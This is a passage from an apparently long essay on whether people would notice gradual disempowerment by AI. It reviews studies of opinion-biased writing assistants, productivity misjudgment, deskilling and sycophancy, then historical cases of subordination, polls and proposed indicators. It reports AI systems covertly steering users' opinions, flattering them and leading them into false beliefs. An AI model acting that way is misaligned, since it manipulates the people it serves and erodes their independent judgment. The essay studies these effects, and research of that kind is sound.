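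Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to conversations in general. Their ratings were lower than average when they seemed to have acted against their values, for example when they regretted sending a message Claude had written. People who had adopted a false belief and seemed to act on it still gave high ratings.

The way the study identified cases could explain why people seem to notice when AI leads them into a bad action but not when it gives them a false belief. The AI classifier identified bad actions partly by looking for regret, and false beliefs by looking for remarks such as "you've opened my eyes". People who express regret will naturally give lower ratings than people who are grateful. The study also looked at each conversation separately, so it would miss someone who stopped believing in the plot a week later.

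Many of these users knew they were handing over decisions. They asked Claude what to do and usually accepted the answer, and a few said things like "I can't think for myself". But they may not have noticed when the advice was bad.

### Writing with a biased assistant

An experiment can test awareness more directly, because the researchers create the influence themselves and then ask people about it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About two thirds of them had an AI assistant that suggested text as they typed. The researchers had instructed it to favour one side, without telling the participants.

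People whose AI writing assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it is good for society, and an assistant critical of social media had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Laziness explains only part of this, because participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and the assistant also influenced people who spent four to six minutes on their posts.

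Only 10% of participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it agreed with them. When it disagreed with them, 30% noticed, but more than half still called it balanced and reasonable. In fact, independent raters found that 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported the side it had been told to favour.

Only 34% of the participants the assistant agreed with, and about 20% of those it disagreed with, thought it had inspired or changed their argument. This is weaker evidence that they were unaware, because an average shift doesn't show whose opinion shifted. If an assistant changes the answers of ten people out of a hundred, many of the other ninety can truthfully say it didn't change theirs. Jakesch and colleagues also waited until the end to ask people what they had thought at the start, and the assistant may have affected those answers too.

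Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, Jakesch and others fixed this second problem in a later study with 2,582 participants, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one of two experiments, they asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant moved towards its side, while the control group's didn't change.

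In the other experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. The assistant moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than a plain list of the same arguments did. It even influenced the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of its suggestions. Again, most participants denied that the assistant had influenced them and thought it was balanced.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) shows one way an assistant could influence someone who rejects its suggestions. People who write with AI spend less time searching their memory for ideas and more time evaluating the AI's. For example, a woman who rejects three AI-generated arguments for standardised tests has still spent a minute thinking about them, when she might have been remembering how much her son hated the tests.

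Williams-Ceci's team also told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift. This surprised Williams-Ceci because similar warnings had worked against misinformation. The result suggests that people can know an assistant is biased and still be unable to resist its influence. If so, telling the public about the influence wouldn't be enough to remove it.

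Other messages may work better. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people rely less on a writing assistant when it is presented as having values. But relying on it less may not protect their opinions, since the assistant in Williams-Ceci's study influenced even people who used none of its words.

These experiments measured opinions soon after people finished writing, so they don't show whether the shift fades within days or grows over years of daily use.

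### Feeling faster

People can also misjudge how long their work takes. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers chose 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI for each task.

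Beforehand, they predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. After each had spent about 30 hours on the tasks, they estimated the cut at 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% *longer* with AI. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger cuts, of 39% and 38%.

The slowdown is uncertain because the study had only 16 programmers. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalysed the data with a method suited to small samples and found an interval from 0.2% faster to 41.6% slower, so AI may have made no difference. But a 20% time saving is far outside that range, so the evidence that the programmers were wrong is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down.

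Their mistake is understandable because they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way.

AI tools have improved much since then. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) studied 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, tasks took 4% less time. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the keenest AI users refused to take part and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The first trial therefore can't be used to judge whether AI speeds programmers up now, but it does show that programmers can work with a tool for weeks and still be wrong about whether it helped.

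Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, found a similar mistake among ordinary users. In three experiments with 2,691 people, they used very simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. In one experiment, some people predicted how long the tasks would take and others did them:

| Average time per task | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
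| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People had a good idea of how fast they were without AI but expected AI to be about twice as fast as it was. On the easier tasks, using AI made them ten seconds slower, largely because they had to type or paste the question into a chat window.

Actual use of AI was also higher than predicted use. One group said they would use it for 33% of the tasks, but a different group, who did the tasks, used it for 47%. The experiment therefore can't show that any particular person misjudged their own habits.

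Practice with AI made people worse at judging whether it saved them time. Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with or without AI, then let them choose whether to use it for the next two. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were more convinced that it was faster. This looks a little like the growing reliance in Oberman's model of an AI adviser, though it happened within a single session and people lost only a few seconds.

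Knowing about the problem may help people correct for it. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers about AI's effect on their work. The median worker said AI made them three times as fast, while the median estimates of how much more valuable it made their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value, and METR suspects they remembered the earlier trial and corrected for it. But they may have corrected too much, or AI may help less with their work, and nobody measured whether their estimates were more accurate.

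### Skills that may be fading

Doctors could lose a skill to AI without noticing. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 doctors in Poland who were experienced in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Their clinics had introduced AI that points out possible growths, and the study compared colonoscopies done *without* AI in the three months before and after the change. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

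That could mean many missed adenomas across a health service, but each doctor did only about 42 of these examinations in the first three months. At the old rate she would find adenomas in about twelve, and at the new rate in nine or ten. She could put the difference down to chance, and might well be right. Someone would have to combine many doctors' records to see the decline.

Budzyń and colleagues may not have found a decline in skill, because they didn't randomise anything and the patients may have been different. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after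 they stopped. Inexperienced doctors found them in 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% after. Their change from before to after wasn't significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

The Norwegian trial was also small, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed. The two studies leave it unclear whether AI makes endoscopists worse. They measured what the doctors found but not what they believed about their own skills, so even if the doctors in Poland did get worse, we can't tell whether they noticed.

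Research on junior programmers has the opposite gap. In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most said they learn less deeply with AI than by reading, research, and trial and error. One said, "sometimes it feels like, without AI, you wouldn't be doing so well." They think they have noticed a loss, but interviews can't show how much they would have learned without AI. They can also compare using AI with reading the documentation and hunting for a bug themselves. Programmers who have only ever worked with AI may find the loss harder to recognise.

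### Choosing the flatterer

AI systems often agree with users and praise them too much, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that people rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers, both when they imagined a situation and when they talked to the AI themselves. They may have mistaken the flattery for good advice, or recognised it and enjoyed it.

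*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) helps to separate these explanations. In one of its experiments, 500 people had short conversations with a flattering AI, a neutral one and one that challenged them, then chose which they would most like to keep talking to. The flattering AI received 54.6% of the choices. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to call its advice the most objective. Many people who chose the flattering AI may therefore not have been fooled about its advice, and may simply have wanted pleasant company, as people often do when they choose friends.

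People like some kinds of flattery more than others. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that they thought better of AI that seemed excited about what they said, but not of AI that was obsequious. A company could therefore remove the obsequiousness, keep the excitement, and have an AI that still flatters people but is more popular and gets fewer complaints.

People may also dislike what AI does and use it anyway. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 2,939 people to write paragraphs about politics with and without AI. Another 11,091 people read the paragraphs without knowing which were written with AI. AI made the writers seem more opinionated, more competent, more positive and more socially privileged. The writers objected to many of these distortions but preferred the AI-assisted text even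 after the researchers made them aware of the problem.

Röttger and colleagues were able to reduce the distortions people objected to, but users were then less willing to accept the text. So companies that want to keep their customers have a reason to leave the distortions in. This fits Davidson's story about people choosing AI that plays down the danger, except that these users knew about the problem and didn't deny it.

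Ordinary training may not correct this either. *Who's in Charge?* tested a preference model, an AI system that scores answers so that developers can train an assistant to give better ones, on 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. Developers had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but choosing the answers it scored highest did not greatly change how often disempowering ones appeared.

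### From one user to a whole country

None of this shows that a society could lose its influence without noticing. The writing experiments lasted minutes and the Polish study compared two three-month periods, while a gradual loss of human primacy could take decades.

The participants were also wrong about smaller things. A programmer who wrongly thinks AI saves him time can still decide what to build, and can still vote. *Who's in Charge?* points out that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without situational disempowerment. The insurer's former claims handlers might understand exactly what had happened to them and act on their own values every day, but they would still have lost the influence their jobs gave them.

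Small individual mistakes could matter more if most people in a country used the same AI, because its bias could mislead them all in the same way. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises this possibility in its report on Williams-Ceci's study. A shift of ten percentage points, like the one Jakesch and colleagues measured, would be enough to decide many referendums. But rival assistants could push people in different directions, and voters also hear from their friends, newspapers and opponents.

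A society can also know about an influence that many of its members don't notice in themselves. Each participant in these experiments saw only their own case, but the researchers could compare many people. They found that biased assistants change people's opinions, though most of the people affected didn't realise it, and anyone can now read the published results.

Researchers can make such comparisons only while some people still work without AI. METR has already had trouble with this. Some programmers refused to take part in its follow-up, which also paid less than the first trial, and their refusals made the results an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping. One programmer who did take part compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Measuring AI's effect on a whole country's politics would be even harder, because researchers can't compare the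 country with a version of itself that doesn't have AI.

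## Have subordinate groups in the past known that they were subordinate?

As far as anyone can tell, most subordinate groups have known that they were subordinate. Slaves and serfs who bowed to their masters in public often mocked them in private, and the Roman senators who lost their republic knew who had taken it. But historians can only study people who left some trace of what they thought, so a group that never noticed its subordination would be hard to find. Social theorists still disagree about what it means when people with good reason to complain stay quiet.

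### Power that leaves no grievance

The political theorist Steven Lukes thinks the most effective kind of power leaves people with nothing they want to complain about. Lukes (2021), in *Power*, distinguishes three views of power, which he first set out in 1974. Suppose a factory fills a town with smoke. On the first view, researchers identify who has power by watching open disputes, so the factory has power if it wins a council vote on the smoke. On the second, the factory may also have power if its friends keep the smoke off the council's agenda while people grumble about it at home. Lukes adds a third possibility, in which the townspeople never think to object because they grew up seeing smoke as a sign of prosperity.

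Steven Lukes writes that people may accept their position because they can't imagine an alternative, think it is natural, or believe God ordained it. He calls preventing grievances by shaping people's beliefs in this way "the supreme and most insidious exercise of power".

The philosopher Jon Elster objected that rulers can't produce resignation on purpose, because it arises only as a by-product of something else. Lukes sees no reason to believe this, and says that in any case power can shape people's desires without anyone intending it to. If he is right, an AI system that wrote most of a country's news could lead people to accept AI government without any plan to do so.

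Lukes's theory is hard to test, because a contented population looks the same whether or not power has shaped its wants. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, the political scientists behind the second view, thought that if everyone appeared to accept the status quo, no observer could tell whether the agreement was genuine, and they suggested leaving the problem to a philosopher. Lukes thinks evidence can settle it, but only evidence of what people would want if nobody had this power over them. He admits that this idea has a bad history, in which Communists assigned workers a set of "real interests" and dismissed any worker who disagreed as a victim of false consciousness. Anyone who tells the contented citizens of an AI-run country that they have lost something without knowing it could make the same mistake.

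### Silence in a coal valley

Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1982) is the best-known attempt to find Lukes's third kind of power in a real place. Gaventa studied Clear Fork Valley, a coal-mining area on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee, and asked why people there put up with so much. The valley was rich in coal, but its people were poor, with high unemployment, malnutrition and black lung disease. A British company, the American Association, held most of the land and coal. Its chairman was a former Lord Mayor of London, and according to Facing South's *In Appalachia*, the company's listed value was 0.5 per cent of his estimated personal wealth.

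Residents voted for conservative candidates in local elections. They also opposed a reform movement in their trade union, although its demands were much like their own complaints. Challenging the union's leaders could be dangerous. In 1969 gunmen murdered the reformer Jock Yablonski, and a court later convicted the union's president of ordering the killing.

Gaventa needed a way to tell whether people were content or were being kept quiet. Knowt's *Power and Powerlessness*, a set of study notes on his book, lists several tests. A researcher can watch what people do when the powerful are temporarily weak, or when outsiders offer help and new options. He can also compare the group with equally poor people who live under different power relations. If people start making demands as soon as the pressure eases, their earlier silence probably wasn't agreement. If none of the tests reveals hidden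 discontent, the agreement may be real, which makes the theory much easier to refute than its critics feared.

However, Gaventa found that people kept quiet largely out of fear. Seekings, in *Powerlessness and Politics*, summarises Gaventa's explanation in terms of risks and rewards. People in the valley had acute grievances, but the local elite controlled access to things they needed, and a failed challenge could leave them even poorer, so keeping quiet was sensible. A miner who knows who is exploiting him and says nothing because he might lose his livelihood has noticed his subordination. Gaventa did think that, in extreme cases, power could lead people to accept and even defend an unjust order, but his valley is a weaker example of this than its reputation suggests.

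Seekings used the theory to study black townships around Johannesburg and Pretoria under apartheid, between about 1973 and 1985. Many of them looked quiet from above for years at a time, but he found constant struggle among residents that stopped just short of provoking the state. Residents ran their own courts to keep the police out of their disputes. T. W. Kambule, the principal of Orlando High School in Soweto, ignored the government's rules on teaching in Afrikaans. Officials put him under considerable pressure, but he kept defying them and got away with it.

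Gaventa later accepted that he might have missed something similar. Gaventa (2018) looks back at the study in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley* and describes two community groups that started small in the region and now organise people across Tennessee and Kentucky. Both began when activists researched who owned the land. People already knew they were poor and that the company was powerful, but the ownership records gave them something definite to organise around.

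### What peasants said in private

James C. Scott, a political scientist who had studied peasants in Malaysia, made one of the criticisms that Gaventa found most useful. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott argued that researchers keep mistaking a performance for a belief. The book opens with an Ethiopian proverb about a wise peasant who bows deeply when the great lord passes, and silently farts. A serf who praises his lord to his face contributes to what Scott calls the public transcript. Historians mainly see this transcript because landlords and officials wrote most of the surviving records. In slave quarters, taverns and kitchens, the same people who defer in public produce a *hidden transcript* of complaints, jokes and dreams of revenge.

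Some criticism reaches the public in disguise, through folktales, songs and rumours that nobody has to admit to starting. People also resist through foot-dragging and false compliance, which Scott counts as politics, though historians often ignore them because nobody declares them openly.

He distinguishes two versions of the idea that subordinate people fail to understand their situation. In *thick* false consciousness, they believe the order is just. A serf might think God gave the lord his land and that serfs ought to obey. In *thin* false consciousness, they believe only that the order is inevitable. A serf might think the lord is a thief, but also that there have always been lords and always will be. In the terms used for noticing a loss of primacy, the first serf judges his position to be good, while the second knows it is bad but sees no point in acting.

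Scott rejects both versions for slavery, serfdom and caste. He argues that people in these systems regularly imagined a world in which the masters served and the servants gave orders, and that they acted on this idea when they got the chance. Slaves and peasants rebelled fairly often and almost always lost, so if they misjudged anything, they overestimated their chances of winning.

He allows two exceptions. People may come to accept their subordination if they have a real prospect of rising out of it, or if they have nowhere to talk privately, as in some prisons and thought-reform camps.

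Lukes thinks Scott has proved less than he claims, and reasonably asks, "What about all the unwise peasants?" Scott's cases come mostly from societies with open violence, forced labour and constant humiliation, and Scott himself says that coercion "inoculates" people against willing obedience. A slave whose master whips him doesn't need to persuade himself that he works for good reasons. People with gentler rulers might well be easier to win over. Lukes also points out that the same person can resent an order at one time and believe in it at another.

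Some of Lukes's best examples come from religion. Many traditions have taught people, and women in particular, that submission is a duty, which is the kind of belief the thick version requires. But a sermon on obedience shows only what the preacher wanted people to think, and the congregation may not have agreed.

Scott has much better evidence than Lukes about the societies he studied, because he can cite what people said and did when they thought they were safe. Lukes's reply matters mainly for less violent places, where neither of them has much direct evidence of what people privately believed.

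### Do the disadvantaged defend the system most?

Psychologists have tested a related idea in modern societies, including rich democracies. System justification theory, which John Jost and his colleagues developed, holds that people want to believe their society is fair. In 2003 they used it to predict that poor people may sometimes defend the system even more strongly than the rich do. They reasoned that it is uncomfortable to depend on a system you believe treats you badly, and that most people can't leave. Deciding that the system is fair is one way to relieve this discomfort, and poor people have the most of it.

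This doesn't seem to be generally true. If it were, subordination would tend to stay hidden, since the people with the most to complain about would be the least likely to complain. Brandt (2013), in *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?*, tested the prediction on large surveys from the United States and many other countries and concluded that the effect is not robust. The average relationship was usually close to zero or the opposite of the prediction. FORRT's replication database lists this as a failed replication of the 2003 study, in an entry titled *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance*.

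In a later study, *Subjective Status and Perceived Legitimacy Across Countries*, Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues used new data on 12,788 people from 30 countries. They found that people who thought they had higher status also thought the system was more legitimate. None of the eight factors they tested as possible reasons for a reversal reversed this pattern, though some weakened it.

Disadvantaged people may also praise their society's ideals without believing that it meets them. A cleaner who says that hard work should be rewarded, for example, may be complaining that it isn't. According to *The Meaning and Role of Ideology in System Justification and Resistance* (2013), Americans of every status endorsed the system's ideals more to promote an ideal system than to defend the actual one. Low-status people were more likely to see the gap between the two.

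These results rule out a strong general tendency for the poor to defend the system most, but they are compatible with Lukes's weaker claim that many of the poor accept it. Where the poor are about as satisfied with the system as the rich, it would be odd if all of them privately rejected it. The surveys also cover governments and societies that people already know are unequal, so they can't show how people would answer if they had no idea who was making the decisions.

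### Rome keeps its consuls

The Roman Republic ended without anyone abolishing it. In January 27 BC, Octavian, who had won a series of civil wars, told the senators that he was handing the state back to them and the people. They gave him the name Augustus and command of the provinces where most of the army was stationed. Consuls still took office every year, and the Senate still met and debated. In his account of his career, Augustus wrote that he had more influence than anyone else but no more official power than his colleagues in each office.

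Rome's move from republic to one-man rule under Augustus looks like an ideal example of a loss that went unnoticed because the baseline shifted. The historian Tacitus, a senator writing about a century after Augustus died, says in the *Annals* that Augustus won over the soldiers with gifts, the people with cheap grain and everybody with peace, then gradually took over the work of the Senate, the magistrates and the laws. The boldest opponents had already died in the wars, and the surviving nobles found that the more readily they obeyed, the richer and more honoured they became. By the end of Augustus's life in AD 14, the officials had the same titles as before, and hardly anyone was left who had seen the Republic and could compare it with the new regime.

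Yet plenty of senators noticed their subordination. Fannius Caepio and Varro Murena were executed a few years after the supposed restoration of the Republic, accused of plotting to kill Augustus. Tacitus reports that as Augustus weakened with age, a few people talked, uselessly, about the blessings of freedom. He also says that the next emperor, Tiberius, would leave the Senate muttering in Greek about men so ready to be slaves. In AD 25 the historian Cremutius Cordus went on trial for praising Brutus and calling Cassius the last of the Romans. He starved himself to death and the Senate had his books burned, but people hid copies and published them later. Scott told The Conversation's *When the revolution becomes the state it becomes my enemy again* that every layer of a group has hidden transcripts, and the Roman nobility evidently had one.

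In *The Roman Revolution* (1939), Ronald Syme describes the end of the Roman Republic as a faction's seizure of power, with much fraud and bloodshed. In his account, the old governing class was exhausted and accepted peace as compensation for what it had lost. Its members knew roughly what they had given up. Syme also points out that only a minority of Romans had ever enjoyed political liberty.

Most Romans outside the Senate seem to have minded losing power to the emperors much less than senators did. According to Cassius Dio, who wrote more than two centuries later, a crowd shut the senators in their meeting house during a food shortage in 22 BC and threatened to burn it down unless they made Augustus dictator. Augustus refused the title but took charge of the grain supply. When Tiberius moved the election of magistrates from the popular assembly to the Senate in AD 14, Tacitus says the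 people only grumbled. They may not have seen what they were losing, or they may have seen it clearly and cared more about having enough to eat. We can't tell which from Tacitus, because he was mostly interested in senators.

Noticing their subordination did the senators very little good. Their best chance to reverse it came in January AD 41, when officers of the imperial guard murdered the emperor Caligula. Senators met and seriously discussed restoring the Republic, which Augustus had claimed to restore sixty-seven years earlier. Hardly any of them can have remembered it, so they must have learned about it from books and older relatives. But the guard had found Caligula's uncle Claudius in the palace and wanted him as emperor. The senators had too few soldiers to resist, and their talk of a republic ended within about two days.

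The Roman case therefore supports part of the worry about AI. Familiar offices and better living conditions helped power change hands without much resistance, but the people who had lost the most still understood what had happened. Their loss was unusually easy to understand, because one man, whose face was on the coins, now held the power.

### A ruler who needs nothing

People who worry about AI can reply that all these rulers had to take things from their subjects. A landlord needed the peasants' rent and labour, and Augustus needed soldiers and taxes. Scott's peasants had something to resent every time they handed over part of the harvest or took off their hats. An AI system that ran the economy by itself would not need anyone's rent, and if it were well designed it would not humiliate anyone. The retired nurse would get her pension on time and a polite answer to every question, so she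 would face few of the daily insults that sustained the hidden transcript.

Both of Scott's exceptions might then apply. People whose lives improved every year would have the sense of rising that makes subordination easier to accept, even if they never rose to a position of influence. They might also have fewer private places to talk. Peasants complained to neighbours who had the same landlord, and heard their complaints in return. A lonely pensioner who complains to an AI companion may feel better, but her neighbours won't learn that she shares their complaints.

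The first part of this argument rests on good evidence, since people in the societies Scott studied had daily grievances and talked about them. The conclusion that people without such grievances would stop seeing themselves as subordinate lacks good evidence, because there is no record of a ruler who needed nothing from millions of people and looked after them well for generations. Scott's remark about coercion gives the conclusion some support, but Lukes, who uses the remark, says it is "by no means obviously true".

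The nearest real cases don't fit the argument very well. Roman senators were among the most comfortable people in the ancient world, and many still resented their position, though they had known power and had to flatter an emperor. In Clear Fork Valley, mining has largely disappeared or moved to methods that employ few people, so the landowners need residents' labour much less than before. In *Power and Just Transitions*, Gaventa and Schwartzman find that new forms of power have appeared there while the old ones remain. Residents organised more over the decades when this was happening, but they had grievances, because they were still poor and strip mining was destroying the land around them.

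Ireland is a better test of whether growing prosperity keeps people from protesting. Séamus Power's *The Deprivation-Protest Paradox* (2018) describes how the Irish at first accepted harsh austerity after the economy collapsed in 2008. They held mass demonstrations and clashed with police in 2014 and 2015, when Ireland had the fastest-growing economy in Europe. Power attributes the unrest to a sense that the inequality was unfair. An economy that made everyone richer while their share of it shrank might provoke the same anger, as long as people could see who was getting the rest. The Irish could see this, but it might be harder to see if most of the new wealth went into data centres and power stations that no neighbour owned.

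The belief that subordination is inevitable, which Scott calls thin false consciousness, could become true with AI. Serfs who thought lords were inevitable would have been wrong, since serfdom ended. People who now believe that AI will inevitably take over most decisions may also be wrong, and if enough of them believe it, they may not try to prevent it. But if the handover became irreversible, the same belief would be true, and people would be resigned to their position because they understood it.

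## Could a loss be seen while it can still be reversed?

A slow loss of human primacy would give people time to see it and respond, which is a good reason to doubt that it would go unnoticed. If the ministry in the comfortable country took 20 years to hand its budget over to AI, voters would have four or five general elections to stop it. Davidson similarly argues that the leaders of companies and states would have years to study the danger.

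But the extra time helps only if people see the loss before they lose the means to undo it. Suppose the ministry's last budget writer retires in year 12, and the only school that trains budget writers closes in year 14. If a newspaper exposes the handover in year 8, the government can hire more budget writers. If it publishes the story in year 16, the country will need years to train new ones. A slower handover would give journalists longer to find the story, though that wouldn't help much if nobody kept a record of who wrote the budget.

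Kulveit and colleagues fear that gradual disempowerment could damage how societies usually correct their mistakes, and could cause harms that people can't foresee. But they think people can intervene now. Whether people will do so depends partly on what worries them.

### What Americans tell pollsters

In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults in late September 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be an "extremely" or "very" important goal in the US government's approach to AI (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Only about half said the same of promoting innovation.

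This question measures what people want, which may differ from what they expect. In February, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 5,119 adults what impact AI would have over the next 20 years. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% expected a negative impact on society and 16% a positive one. Most people want human control, but two thirds of Pew's respondents had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

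People are stricter still about particular decisions. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten people surveyed would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or faster medical treatment. Around half would keep AI out of these decisions altogether. Yet 72% had used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024.

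Pew found a similar pattern when it asked 3,488 adults about healthcare in June. People were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to AI deciding insurance claims (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*). The insurer in the earlier example had AI decide claims, and its customers might well have objected if the manager had asked them.

An earlier Pew survey asked about control more directly. According to *Pew research americans want ai out of their personal lives*, 57% of Americans thought they had little or no control over the use of AI in their lives, and 61% wanted more control. But someone who reports little control may be thinking of a loan she didn't get, or of a search engine that shows her AI summaries whether she wants them or not. Her answer also doesn't show that she has lost control, because she may never have had much say over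 banks or search engines.

Pew found in February that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that young adults' concern is rising. This is only weak evidence against a shifting baseline, in which the young accept what their elders resent, because today's young adults grew up before chatbots were common, and their children's views will be a better test.

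### Afraid, but of something else

Public alarm grew quickly in the autumn of 2026. In September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 86% would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down.

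Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further. In September they introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The bill, which hasn't become law, would also pause advanced AI development and outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The public may prefer something milder, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

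People who are afraid of AI may not notice that they are losing influence. Someone who fears a rogue system will watch for signs of one, but may take no interest in whether AI drafts the budget. A ban on superintelligence could also miss this loss of influence, because a ministry can hand its drafting to a much weaker system. A long pause would at least give people more time to find out what they had already handed over.

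Polls that make people choose between fears suggest that they tend to worry more about other harms from AI than about a handover to it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm by themselves. Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* found that voters leaned towards worrying more about economic disruption than about AI falling out of human control.

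Many people think AI is changing who has power. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% said AI companies and developers were encouraging the use of AI to "give themselves more power". This comes closer to recognising a loss of influence, though it concerns power concentration, where other people gain the influence. It also fits the view that the public would notice an elite taking over sooner than a change that no one was directing.

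People also seem to see the danger to others more readily than to themselves. In May, Elon University surveyed 1,505 American adults, including 1,163 who used AI chatbots and similar tools. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, report that 55% weren't confident that other people would keep their ability to think critically, while 15% were. But 42% of users said AI had improved their own critical thinking, and 8% said it had made it worse.

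Both answers could be right, because one is about everybody's future and the other is about users so far. But people who misjudge AI's effect on themselves, as many did in the writing and timing experiments, would answer the same way. Still, 39% of users said they were becoming too dependent on AI for answers. And in a Gallup poll that Saad (2026) describes in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year.

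People can't report an influence they don't know about. When Pew asked whether people ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 60% said they did, 30% said they didn't, and 10% weren't sure.

In October, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) explained gradual disempowerment to a general audience and quoted a researcher who calls it "a civilization-scale problem." The headline suggests that the editors didn't expect most readers to know about it. The coverage shows that awareness of the scenario has spread beyond a few specialists, but it described a possible future rather than a loss viewers had already suffered.

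### What to count

Polls record what people believe about their influence, and those beliefs could be wrong. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure influence in other ways as well. They propose these indicators:

| System | What researchers could track |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP; AI's share, separate from both labour and capital; the fraction of major company decisions that AI mostly makes; how much money AI spends unsupervised |
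| Culture | How much widely consumed content AI creates; how many people have relationships with AI, and how deep these are; how well AI can persuade people or invent ideologies |
| State | How complex laws are; what AI does in courts, policymaking and the security forces; whether voting and other democratic methods still change what happens |

They would also look for early signs that a change in one system was speeding up a change in another, for example by tracking how much lobbying AI does. They admit that much of this is hard to measure because there is no independent standard for how well an economy or a culture serves people. It is also unknown where the dangerous thresholds are. A few current figures show that such indicators can be both useful and misleading.

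**Employees' share of income.** *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income from producing goods and services, in the third quarter of 2026. It adds that 2026 could be the first year since records began in 1929 in which the share is below half. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share at about 60%, but they use a broader measure that allows for the work of the self-employed, so the difference doesn't mean that workers have lost ten percentage points.

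A record low would follow from the argument from need, but higher rents, weaker unions or a few very profitable companies could also cause one. The money that employees lose may go to other people, such as shareholders. The figure is also weak evidence of who makes decisions. If the manager at the insurer approves whatever her AI system recommends, her whole salary still counts as labour income. AI's own share would be more informative, but accountants would have trouble working out how much of the insurer's profit came from its AI and how much from its reputation.

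The streaming service Deezer, in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), says it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams. Many of those streams may have no human listener, since up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If that rate still held, AI tracks would make up less than half a percent of real people's listening.

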